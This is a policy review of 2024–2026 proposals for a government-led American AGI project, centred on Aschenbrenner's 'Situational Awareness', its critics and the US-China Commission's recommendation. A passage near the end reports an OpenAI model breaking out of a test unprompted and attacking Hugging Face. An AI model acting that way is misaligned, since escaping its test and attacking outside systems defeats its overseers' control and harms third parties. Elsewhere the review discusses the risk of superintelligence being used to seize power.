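# Proposals for a Government-Led American AGI Project, 2024 to 2026

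## Background: the authors, the Commission and the Manhattan Project

Since 2024 several American writers and one official commission have proposed that the US government lead the development of artificial general intelligence, as it did with the atomic bomb in the Second World War. Two texts set off most of the discussion. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays forecasting that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure such an effort, people in the Silicon Valley AI scene had discussed the idea for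 years before Aschenbrenner brought it to a wide audience.

Either proposal would change who builds advanced AI. Private companies have developed today's leading systems with little state involvement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with the history of nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions vary slightly. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), a critical reading of Aschenbrenner, ties the term to complex knowledge work. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The supposed route from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability that would begin once AI systems could do AI research themselves, because each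 generation would speed up work on the next.

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. It becomes harder as systems improve, because people can check less of the work of a system that outperforms them. Aschenbrenner calls the problem of aligning superhuman systems "superalignment".

A trained AI model consists of numbers called model weights. RAND, the policy research organisation, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner calls a model "just a large file of numbers on a server". Anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it.

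### Aschenbrenner and *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated as valedictorian in 2021, at nineteen, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. At OpenAI he was an initial member of the Superalignment team and worked under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike on methods for aligning systems much smarter than their human supervisors. Dubach (2026) recalls in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a commentator's review of the forecasts, that OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. The company dissolved the team about three weeks before the essays appeared, and Leike left, complaining that safety had taken second place to products.

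By then Aschenbrenner had also left OpenAI, which dismissed him in April 2024. He says, as The New Atlantis reports, that he had asked outside experts to comment on a document about safety research, and that OpenAI regarded this as leaking sensitive information. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Dubach summarises, he added that he had sent the board a memo about security. He said the exit discussions touched on this memo, his views about nationalizing AGI and his refusal to sign an employees' letter in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The two accounts are compatible, but nearly all the detail comes from Aschenbrenner, and Dubach notes that OpenAI has not commented publicly on the specifics. Aschenbrenner also says he gave up close to a million dollars in vested equity by turning down a departure agreement with a non-disparagement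 clause.

He then founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which he launched alongside the essays. He stands to gain if investors believe in the boom he predicts, which is a reason to check his figures. This financial interest is a weaker reason to doubt his politics, because state control of the leading companies could hurt his fund. Dubach reads the fund as a hedge, a way to collect private profits before the state takes control.

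People who write about AI risk tend to place Aschenbrenner in or near the safety camp, and there is support for this in the series. He dedicates it to Sutskever, thanks Leike and Holden Karnofsky (a founder of Open Philanthropy, long a major funder of AI safety research) for formative discussions, and devotes a chapter to alignment, which he considers unsolved but solvable. He is more optimistic than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who think building superintelligence with current methods would probably end in catastrophe. But his job had been to find ways of keeping superhuman AI under human control, which gives his call for a national crash programme a different standing from the same call by a defence contractor.

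"Situational Awareness" runs to 165 pages and about 50,000 words, according to Axios (*Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). Aschenbrenner says that each essay can stand alone, but the argument is cumulative.

"Situational Awareness" starts with a forecast that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power that developers use to train their best models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly a factor of three, and better algorithms add about as much again, so "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. To this he adds gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing practical limits on what a model can do, such as by turning a chatbot into an agent that uses a computer. Effective compute grew by about five orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023.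 In his comparison, OpenAI's models went from the ability of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school pupil over the same period. He expects a similar increase in effective compute by 2027 to produce a similar jump in ability.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the inputs continuing to grow at that pace and on the same growth continuing to produce the same improvement. On the first point, The New Atlantis cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight or nine months, a rate only slightly slower than Aschenbrenner's. The magazine finds the argument otherwise straightforward and persuasive, but on the second point it objects that Aschenbrenner follows a habit of computer scientists and reduces general intelligence to success on exams, programming problems and similar tests.

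The second chapter describes how AGI would lead to superintelligence. Hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI doing AI research could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, a decade of progress comes to five orders of magnitude, so better algorithms alone would repeat the whole gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in one year.

The next four chapters cover the obstacles: building trillion-dollar computing clusters and the power stations to run them, the theft of weights and research secrets, alignment, and competition with China. They supply the premises for "The Project", the chapter in which he predicts that the national security state will take over.

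Aschenbrenner's later chapters build on his earlier claims, so a reader who doubts the intelligence explosion has little reason to share the urgency of the later chapters. But a reader could fully accept the explosion and still reject the government project, and much of the criticism of Aschenbrenner has come from people who do both.

### The Commission

The second proposal comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a standing body that Congress created in October 2000, through that year's defence authorization act, to report on how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. According to the Commission's *About Us* page, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader each appoint three of its twelve members for renewable two-year terms. Each party's leaders therefore fill half the seats.

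The founding statute of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reproduced in its *Charter*, requires members to have expertise in national security and relations with China, and to hold security clearances. The Commission can hold hearings and request information from the Department of Defense, the CIA and other agencies. It must send Congress a report by 1 December each year, in public and classified versions. The statute lists eleven subjects for the report, from weapons proliferation to the safety of Chinese food imports. It does not name artificial intelligence as one of them, but the Commission can cover it under China's military strategy, its cyber operations and technology transfers.

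Each report must also include recommendations for action by Congress, the President or both. The statute does not require either to follow the recommendations or respond to them. The Commission runs no programmes and has only the money it needs to operate. Its 2024 request that Congress fund an AGI programme was non-binding advice from a bipartisan panel.

### The Manhattan Project

Both proposals take the Manhattan Project as their model. Aschenbrenner recounts its early history at some length as evidence that the American government reacts late to a new technology and then very fast. The Department of Energy's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), supports this outline but shows that some details were more complicated.

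In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the émigré physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. He believed that the German government was already supporting such research. Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, delivered the letter in October, and within days the President set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium. The first federal funding was only $6,000, provided in February 1940 for graphite and uranium oxide that Szilard and Enrico Fermi needed for their experiments at Columbia. In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner converts this to about $135,000 today and repeats Szilard's complaint that slow and short-sighted authorities delayed the project by at least a year.

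Scientists' doubts also caused delay. In 1939 Fermi himself saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb." As late as the summer of 1941, two reviews by the National Academy of Sciences disappointed Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research. The first put the earliest date for a bomb at 1945, and the second offered no prospect of immediate applications. Gosling credits the change in outlook to the MAUD report, a British study that reached Bush in July 1941. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for an enormous explosion and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. This history fits Aschenbrenner's larger point, that governments move once scientists agree, better than it fits his remarks about incompetent officials.

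On 9 October 1941 Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but to go no further than research. An American review broadly confirmed the British findings on 6 November. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, and nine days later a high-level conference approved Bush's new organisation. Roosevelt gave his handwritten "OK" on 19 January 1942. In *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a study for Congress, Stine (2009) treats that note as tentative approval and dates the final decision to build a bomb to December 1942. December 1941, Aschenbrenner's date for the full-scale effort, is therefore a fair date for the turning point, which came more than two years after Einstein's letter.

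Fear that Germany would build a bomb first drove the American programme, and according to Gosling the Allies did not lose that fear until 1944. In fact, German scientists were little closer to a weapon at the end of the war than at its start. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

The Manhattan Project was highly secret. Stine recounts that the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting sites, and that in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding while they "remained completely in the dark". Aschenbrenner does not want to repeat this, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of an AGI project. However, he overstates the secrecy when he writes that even the Vice President did not know about the project. Henry Wallace,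 who was Vice President until January 1945, was briefed in July 1941, convened the December conference and sat on the small group that set atomic policy. Aschenbrenner may have meant Wallace's successor, Harry Truman.

Almost every later proposal cites the Manhattan Project's costs, usually alongside those of the Apollo programme. The figures below are Stine's.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo programme |
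|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 |
| Total cost (2008 dollars) | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Average per year (2008 dollars) | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| Share of federal spending, peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Share of GDP, peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The total cost of $2.2 billion, in dollars of the time, was about fifteen times the original estimate of $148 million, which covered a shorter period. Stine dates the Manhattan Project's peak to 1946, the year after the war ended, so the figure of 0.4% of GDP is best taken as rough. Aschenbrenner uses it too. The New Atlantis puts this at about $100 billion a year in today's economy, and points out that Aschenbrenner expects AGI to need about $1 trillion a year, ten times as much. By his own numbers, the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to how much AGI would cost.

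Stine examined whether the two programmes could serve as models for energy research, and her criteria apply reasonably well to AI. Both programmes had one clear goal and the government as their customer. Energy research has several goals that sometimes conflict, and its results must sell on the market. AGI falls somewhere between. Its advocates describe a single goal, but no test would show that it had been reached as clearly as the July 1945 explosion in New Mexico showed that the bomb worked, and the companies closest to AGI already sell their models to the public.

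### Earlier uses of the analogy

Calls for a new Manhattan Project are common in American politics. In 2009, for example, the House of Representatives voted 256 to 172 against an amendment containing a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence".

At first, the phrase "Manhattan Project" in AI referred to an effort to make AI safe. In May 2023 Samuel Hammond published *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety* in Politico. He opened with the danger of a superintelligent machine turning against its human creators, and wrote that many experts on global risk considered uncontrolled AI the most likely way for humanity to wipe itself out. He described the essay in the same terms a week later in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), on the Foundation for American Innovation's website. An essay in Salon that month, *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023), proposed a "San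 Francisco Project" with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists would work out how to build safe AI "rather than building a weapon".

By the autumn of 2024 people were using the phrase in both senses. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, observed that many were asking for a Manhattan Project for AI, either to advance the technology or to keep its development within safe and prudent limits. A month later the Commission recommended a project of the first kind. Epoch AI, in *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, later interpreted the phrase to mean a project with three features: the US government starts it, it pools private computing resources, and its spending on computing reaches a share of GDP like that of the Manhattan or Apollo programme at its peak. These features do not include safety research, which was the whole purpose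 of Hammond's version.

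## Aschenbrenner's case for a government AGI project

Aschenbrenner's proposal joins the two senses of the phrase. He expects the government to take charge of building superintelligence, quickly, and one of his reasons for accepting this is that he does not trust private companies to build it safely. He makes the case in Situational Awareness' *The Project*, a chapter that mixes prediction, history and exhortation and takes several steps for granted. With those steps filled in from the rest of the series, the argument runs as follows:

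1. AI companies will reach AGI around 2027, and AGI will lead to superintelligence by about 2030.
2. A lead of months or a few years in superintelligence will give a country a decisive advantage, meaning enough military or economic superiority to defeat any rival.
3. China and other hostile states will try to build superintelligence or steal it, and private companies cannot stop the theft.
4. Alarming events will convince American officials of all this before superintelligence exists.
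5. Governments do not leave a technology that decides wars in private hands.
6. Neither competing companies nor ordinary regulation can cope with the problems of command, security and safety that superintelligence brings.
7. A single national effort that absorbs the leading companies can cope with them better than any other arrangement.

Conclusion: the government will take charge of one merged AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and no other option is sane.

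### How he expects it to happen

Aschenbrenner's model for the political reaction is Covid. In late February 2020, he recalls in Situational Awareness, he could see the epidemic growing exponentially while the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. All he could do was buy masks and bet against the stock market. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He thinks AI will go the same way, with officials ignoring the trend until its effects are close and frightening and then responding clumsily on a huge scale. He saw a first taste of this in 2023, when AGI went from a fringe topic to the subject of Senate hearings, and he thinks a couple more years like that one will be enough. His dates are these:

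| Period | AI | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | Models beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving; AI brings large technology companies over $100 billion a year | Excitement about AI spreads everywhere, and some companies are worth $10 trillion |
| 2026–2027 | Capabilities keep jumping each year | The mood in Washington turns sombre, and officials ask whether they need an AGI Manhattan Project |
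| 2027–2028 | AI agents begin to automate software engineering and other office work | The Project is under way |
| 2028–2029 | The intelligence explosion is under way | The Project manages it |
| By 2030 | Superintelligence exists | The US uses it to stabilise the world |

Aschenbrenner's case depends on AGI arriving around 2027, a forecast that drew early criticism. In August 2024 Kannegieter argued that language models could not reason about unfamiliar problems, that high-quality training data might run out by 2028, and that nobody knew how to stop models from inventing facts. His evidence included a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. Models have since passed that human average, and Dubach found in May 2026 that most of Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts had come true or were on track. High test scores do not prove that AI can do nearly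 all cognitive work, so the date remains uncertain, but much of the 2024 evidence against it is outdated.

Aschenbrenner's other precedent is Szilard, whose warnings had little effect until most physicists agreed with him. He expects a similar consensus to form among AI scientists, executives and officials as each larger model follows his trend lines. The parallel is loose because physicists could estimate by 1941 how much uranium a bomb would need, while AI researchers have no such calculation for AGI. They can only extrapolate from computing power and test results, so they may not agree until AGI is already running.

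A shock could speed up government involvement. Aschenbrenner suggests that a model might hack critical systems on its own or help novices make biological weapons. Investigators might also discover that Chinese intelligence has penetrated the AI companies. He thinks such a discovery is fairly likely to be a major factor, since every senator and national security official would have a strong opinion about it.

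Aschenbrenner expects a looser organisation than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. He writes that it need not be literal nationalization, with researchers on the military payroll. The Department of Defense might deal with AI companies as it deals with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, or the government might form a joint venture with them and the companies that run large data centres. The AI companies would "voluntarily" agree to merge (the quotation marks are his). He compares this to the safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. In a footnote he calls this arrangement "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction, because the companies that help make nuclear weapons are never allowed to hold a finished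 one.

He was looser still in his interview with Patel, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, released alongside the essays. He said the companies would play the leading role and the result would look closer to Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 federal programme that paid several companies to develop Covid vaccines in parallel.

### His five reasons

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that he would almost never recommend heavy government involvement in industry, and that he thought the same about AGI until he joined an AI company. He gives five reasons for making an exception.

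**Military importance.** Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. An earlier chapter of Situational Awareness uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. The American-led coalition, whose weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect, because a billion automated scientists could do decades of military research very quickly. He thinks such a lead would probably be enough to defeat even a nuclear power. Better sensors could find its submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

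The Gulf War is no evidence for the claim about deterrence, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the claim depends on machines that nobody has built. But the case for military involvement does not depend on that claim, because officials who thought it even fairly likely that their weapons would soon be obsolete would want to be closely involved. This reason does not favour either public or private ownership. Aschenbrenner says that the work will be a defence project "whether nominally private or not".

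**The chain of command.** If a private company built superintelligence, its chief executive or a nonprofit board would control it. Aschenbrenner thinks whoever controlled it could plausibly overthrow the government, even without the staff's cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. He compares private control to giving Elon Musk final command of the nuclear arsenal. He prefers to rely on the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, which have restrained American governments for more than two hundred years. He says the special governance of AI companies failed its first test, which Dubach explains was the OpenAI board's removal of Altman. About 700 employees threatened to resign, and he was back within five days.

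Aschenbrenner calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century defender of inherited institutions. Dubach objects that Burke distrusted any rapid change, and that putting a whole field of research under one command in a year or two would be very rapid. Patel objects more directly that the President would then hold the power that Aschenbrenner would deny to a company's chief executive. Whether public institutions could restrain a President in that position is a separate question.

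**Security.** Aschenbrenner says that the threat of theft is in some sense enough to require a government project. He wants to protect model weights and algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that let a developer get more out of the same chips. In the security chapter of Situational Awareness, he estimates that within a few years these methods could be worth ten to a hundred times as much computing power. The companies were badly prepared in 2024. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of them, rated itself at level 0 on its own published scale, where level 4 gave some chance of resisting the most capable states.

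He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that, even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project would bring the probability below 10%. The government can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison, guard data centres and draw on the expertise of the National Security Agency (NSA). *America's Superintelligence Project* starts from the same premise, that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company, but warns that securing a national project would not be easy.

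Much of this rests on one anonymous estimate and on what people in the industry assume. The solid public evidence is narrower and includes the arrest of a Chinese national for stealing AI code from Google. Some of Aschenbrenner's own examples also weaken his case. He notes that private quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. His list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government, whose security record he admits is imperfect. It is still hard to see how a company could match a state's powers of vetting and punishment. But the government could use those powers on behalf of several companies at once, and none of the measures he lists requires them to merge.

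Aschenbrenner doesn't trust either startups or regulators to make safety decisions under pressure. AI companies promise to take precautions when the time comes, but he expects commercial competition to lead at least some of them to cut corners. If the US wanted to spend part of its lead on safety work, its companies would have to slow down together. He thinks regulation might be good enough if AI developed slowly, but argues that it would fail in an intelligence explosion, because the situation would change every week while regulators take years to run evaluations and negotiate standards.

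In an example from Situational Awareness, a team's alignment measurements look ambiguous, and it could delay the next training run by three months to learn more. But intelligence reports say that China has stolen the weights and started its own intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner wants people used to wartime decisions to decide whether to delay. When Patel asked whether a government project would be just as bureaucratic, Aschenbrenner repeated the comparison with war. In the chapter, he admits that he is not confident the government would be competent.

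The example does show that somebody needs access to secret intelligence, authority over every leading developer and the ability to act within days. Ordinary regulators have none of these, but a President with emergency powers to stop a training run would have all three without the government running any laboratory.

**Stabilising the international situation.** Aschenbrenner expects a century of technical progress within a few years. The government would have to protect data centres from attack, harden infrastructure against superhuman hacking, find defences against new biological weapons and shut down dangerous superintelligences built carelessly by other countries. It would also have to stop Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups from threatening everyone else with weapons designed by their own AI. These are jobs for a state, and they require it to have superintelligence, but it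 could obtain the technology without developing it. In the interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner mentions the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, as a way to obtain the companies' computing power.

Aschenbrenner wants the government to reserve the military uses for itself and, once the danger has passed, let the companies sell civilian ones, much as Boeing used its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner. Patel doubted that this would happen again, because civilian nuclear power came about a decade after the bomb, whereas AI can do everything at once. He said the companies in the project would come out decades ahead of the rest of the economy and asked what anyone else would have to trade with them. Aschenbrenner replied only that distribution was a separate issue and would be "rough".

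### Allies and everyone else

The Project would have two outer circles, the inner one made up of close allies. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner models this circle on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' work on nuclear weapons. They agreed not to use the weapons against each other, or against anyone else without both countries' consent. In Aschenbrenner's version, Britain would contribute London-based DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain, and other NATO members would add industrial capacity. He hopes the allies would also act as a check on how the US used superintelligence.

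The wider offer would go to other countries, including dictatorships. Aschenbrenner compares it to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, and to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. The US would share the civilian benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against countries that accepted. In return, they would give up any superintelligence projects of their own, make safety commitments about the AI they used, and accept limits on applications that could also serve as weapons.

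In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls an early treaty with China "fanciful" because a country that secretly broke it might gain a decisive advantage within months. He would wait until the US was clearly going to win, then promise China non-interference and a share of the benefits if it accepted nonproliferation and safety rules. He expects China to agree because it would know it had lost. He also hopes the deal would prevent a last attempt to sabotage the Western effort.

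But China would have strong reason to act before that point, while sabotage could still change the outcome. Patel asked why China would not invade Taiwan, where the US gets its chips, or blow up a data centre in Arizona. Aschenbrenner replied that the US would probably have to threaten nuclear retaliation to protect its data centres, and he writes elsewhere that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous". His plan also requires China to trust a promise that the US would soon be able to break safely.

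Dubach doubts the nuclear comparison because a bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which governments can control, while anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them without limit. A commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a July 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner, offers a partial answer. Advanced chips, and the clusters costing around $100 billion built from them, may be the equivalent of enriched uranium because they are scarce, expensive and hard to hide. That could stop other countries from training a leading model, but it would do much less against a country that had stolen one, which would need only enough chips to run it. The wider offer therefore depends on the security that the Project is supposed to provide.

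### A forecast and a recommendation

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is descriptive, a prediction that there will be a government project whether or not anyone likes it. But he also writes in Situational Awareness that of the available options "The Project is the only sane one". Supporting the prediction requires evidence of how officials behave, while supporting the recommendation requires comparing the likely results of a government takeover with those of the alternatives.

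Aschenbrenner's five reasons mostly support his view that there should be a government AGI project, since they list what would go wrong if companies built superintelligence alone. They support his forecast that there will be one only if officials notice the same dangers and reach the same conclusion, and he describes Washington as dysfunctional and expects it to be "incredibly late and hamfisted". The evidence for the forecast is therefore mainly historical. Covid shows that Congress can spend enormous sums once it is frightened, but the government did not take over the vaccine makers, so the example does not show that it takes over companies whose products it needs.

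In the interview with Patel he was more hesitant, saying that he had "very mixed feelings" about a government project and would rather use superintelligence to cure diseases. He also agreed that if AGI had arrived in 2005, when the US had no serious rival, there would have been more room for the government to stay out. So his recommendation depends heavily on the rivalry with China.

Aschenbrenner calls the Project inevitable, which would make it pointless to argue for or against it. He says the open questions are when it starts, which allies join and whether the people in charge are competent. He concludes that earlier is better, because officials would need a couple of years to improve security, learn about the technology and build a working merged laboratory. This is good advice if the alternative is the same project begun later in a panic, but much weaker if the government could instead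 supervise several companies and never merge them. By calling the Project inevitable, he leaves that alternative out. His forecast may also influence the outcome, which is why *Against Aschenbrenner* calls it "performative". Kannegieter worries about the deadline in particular. He writes that leaders who believe a struggle for survival will be over in three years could justify almost anything, including nationalizing AI companies and restricting foreign researchers.

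On competence, Aschenbrenner complained that hardly anyone had worked out how to organise such a project. Others have since started this work. For example, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes four priorities and seven safety features for a project under direct government control.

### From involvement to a merger

Aschenbrenner's forecast that the government will get involved requires only that AI matters to military power, that foreign states want to steal it, and that officials notice. These premises could all hold even if AGI arrived years late and gave nobody a decisive advantage. A single merged programme requires several more. Aschenbrenner sometimes argues as if the first three were enough, for example when he asks Patel whether anyone really thinks that a private company would be left in charge of a billion superintelligent scientists. He later says that the two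 of them are only debating the form of government involvement, but the form is what distinguishes a Manhattan Project from ordinary defence policy.

Aschenbrenner's case depends partly on the claim that the government can protect the military value of AGI only by controlling the industry that produces it. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts his forecasts about investment, AGI and its military importance but rejects this claim. Armed forces also depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computers, and governments mostly just buy them. A B-2 bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but the government can guard the blueprints and the last few production steps and leave most of the supply chain open. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state oversees so much of their production.

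On this view, AGI will be like electricity if a model needs a lot of extra software and information before it is useful to an army. The essay cites Aschenbrenner's own account of "unhobbling" as support. GPT-4 by itself solved about 2% of the problems on a test of real software problems, while Devin, which adds software to make a model work as an agent, solved 14 to 23%.

This objection was stronger in 2024 than it is now. The commenter who compared chips to enriched uranium pointed out that such software is cheap to write, which leaves the model as the part worth stealing. Models have also become more dangerous. In *Locked Down*, a summer 2026 essay on growing state control of AI, Leicht describes how an OpenAI model broke out of a test without being told to and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Electricity doesn't act this way, so Aschenbrenner's comparison with nuclear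 weapons looks better after such an event. But the most direct conclusion is that someone should guard the weights and restrict access to them, and separate companies could do both under government orders.

A merger must also speed up American AI development, or at least not slow it much. Patel pointed out that at least three companies had their own teams training large models, and asked who would make the decisions if they became one. Aschenbrenner answered that Google had merged its two AI laboratories, Brain and DeepMind, and that this had been "a little messy" but fine. As Patel replied, the two already belonged to the same company and merged at a much earlier stage. One reorganisation inside Google is weak evidence that bitter rivals could merge in the middle of a race. A merger would have a real advantage, because the country could use all its AI chips for one effort. The need for government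 funding is a weaker argument, since Aschenbrenner concedes that private companies might be able to finance even the trillion-dollar cluster, though with difficulty.

The warning must also come early enough, and Aschenbrenner's claims conflict on whether it will. His comparison with Covid implies that the government will react at the last moment. But he writes in Situational Awareness that protecting weights from a determined state will probably take many years of preparation, including new hardware and differently designed clusters. If officials recognize the threat only in 2027 and AGI arrives that year, the Project will begin too late to prevent the theft he uses to justify it.

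Another commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* says the government would have time to act if AI that could do many jobs arrived several years before AI that could do AI research. Governments would see the economic effects and could take control of the world's large stocks of chips before an intelligence explosion began. If the first system to alarm them can already do AI research, many other developers may be close behind, and seizing one company would gain a year at most.

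Lastly, the argument works only if every arrangement short of a merger is worse. Patel described one to Aschenbrenner in which several companies keep competing, the government helps with their security, and they consult the President's national security adviser before each large training run. Aschenbrenner responded by asking whether the head of an AI company should launch cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. Company heads clearly should not, but the government can reserve attacks for itself without merging the companies that make its weapons, as it does with aircraft. Aschenbrenner's own models for the Project did not require a merger either. Boeing and Lockheed Martin are competitors, and Warp Speed backed several vaccines because nobody knew which would work.

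Patel also argued that nationalization is hard to reverse, so the government should wait until it knows how fast AI is developing. Aschenbrenner agreed that nobody would nationalize before the situation was clear. If so, looser forms of control will come first, and the case for a merger will depend on how well those controls work. By the summer of 2026, Leicht thought the government and the leading companies were close to a "public-private partnership in all but name". Officials had delayed the release of some models and restricted access to others, but the companies were still separate and competing.

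## The Commission's recommendation and the evidence about China

Five months after Aschenbrenner published his essays, the Commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation, in its *2024 Report to Congress* (19 November 2024), was about 130 words long and did not say which agency should run the programme, what it should cost or when it should succeed.

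The two halves of the Commission's definition of AGI don't match. The Commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and says these systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". (MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted the second half with "usurp" instead of "surpass".) The second half is close to what most writers call superintelligence, and a system that only equalled people would not meet it. A company might build a system that matches human experts years before it could build one that beats the best of them at everything, and officials would not know which of these they were paying for.

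The proposal is number 1 of 32 recommendations, partly because the list follows the order of the chapters and the chapter on emerging technologies is the first with any recommendations. The shorter list of ten key recommendations is better evidence of the proposal's standing, because it does not follow chapter order. The AGI programme comes first there too, ahead of ending the duty exemption for parcels worth under $800 and repealing China's normal trade status. In their covering letter, the chairman and vice chair called these ten the most important for Congress to act on, but did not say that they were ranked. All twelve members voted for the report, but they voted on it as a whole, so how much each of them wanted an AGI programme cannot be inferred from the vote.

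The Commission heard 59 witnesses at six public hearings that year. None of the hearings had AGI as its stated subject. The closest was *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), which commissioners Michael Wessel and Jacob Helberg co-chaired on 1 February. Luong (2024) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, testified there about China's investment in AI and the institutions that drive its commercial development.

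### Contracts and a priority rating

The Commission named two instruments. The first was "broad multiyear contracting authority" for the executive branch, with funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress usually appropriates money one year at a time, which makes it hard for an agency to commit to buying from a company for several years. Multiyear authority lets the agency make that commitment, and the company can rely on it to borrow and build. The Commission referred to multiple companies and did not mention merging them.

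Its other instrument was a "DX rating" for items in the AI "ecosystem". The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) describes the rating system in *Defense Priorities & Allocations System (DPAS)*. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the President can require companies to give preference to national defence orders, and an order's rating determines how much preference it gets.

There are two ratings, DO and the higher DX. According to the Department of Defense (2022), only the Secretary of Defense can approve a DX rating, and the vast majority of the department's contracts are rated DO. NDIA, the American defence industry's trade association, tells companies that very few programmes have a DX rating. Once a programme has one, the agency buying for that programme puts the rating on the contracts and orders.

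A supplier that receives a rated order generally must accept it, even if its order book is full. SkyWater Technology, an American chipmaker, lists mandatory acceptance among the rules in its *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025). The main exception is an order that the supplier could not deliver on time even by giving it priority. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, explains that the supplier must reject such an order, tell the customer the earliest date it can manage, and offer to accept the order for that date.

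The supplier then rearranges its production. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Priority ratings*, DX orders take preference over DO orders, and both take preference over unrated orders. The supplier has to delay other customers' orders only as much as the rated orders' delivery dates require. Suppose a factory can finish ten large electrical transformers in June. It has promised four to a naval shipyard under a DO-rated order and six to a private data centre under an unrated order. An order then arrives for seven more, due in June, for a data centre in the AGI programme.

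| Customer | Rating | Transformers due in June | Transformers delivered in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI programme | DX | 7 | 7 |
| Naval shipyard | DO | 4 | 3 |
| Private data centre | None | 6 | 0 |

The shipyard gets its last transformer in July, and the private data centre's order comes after that. If the AGI programme had not needed its transformers until August, the factory might have met all its delivery commitments.

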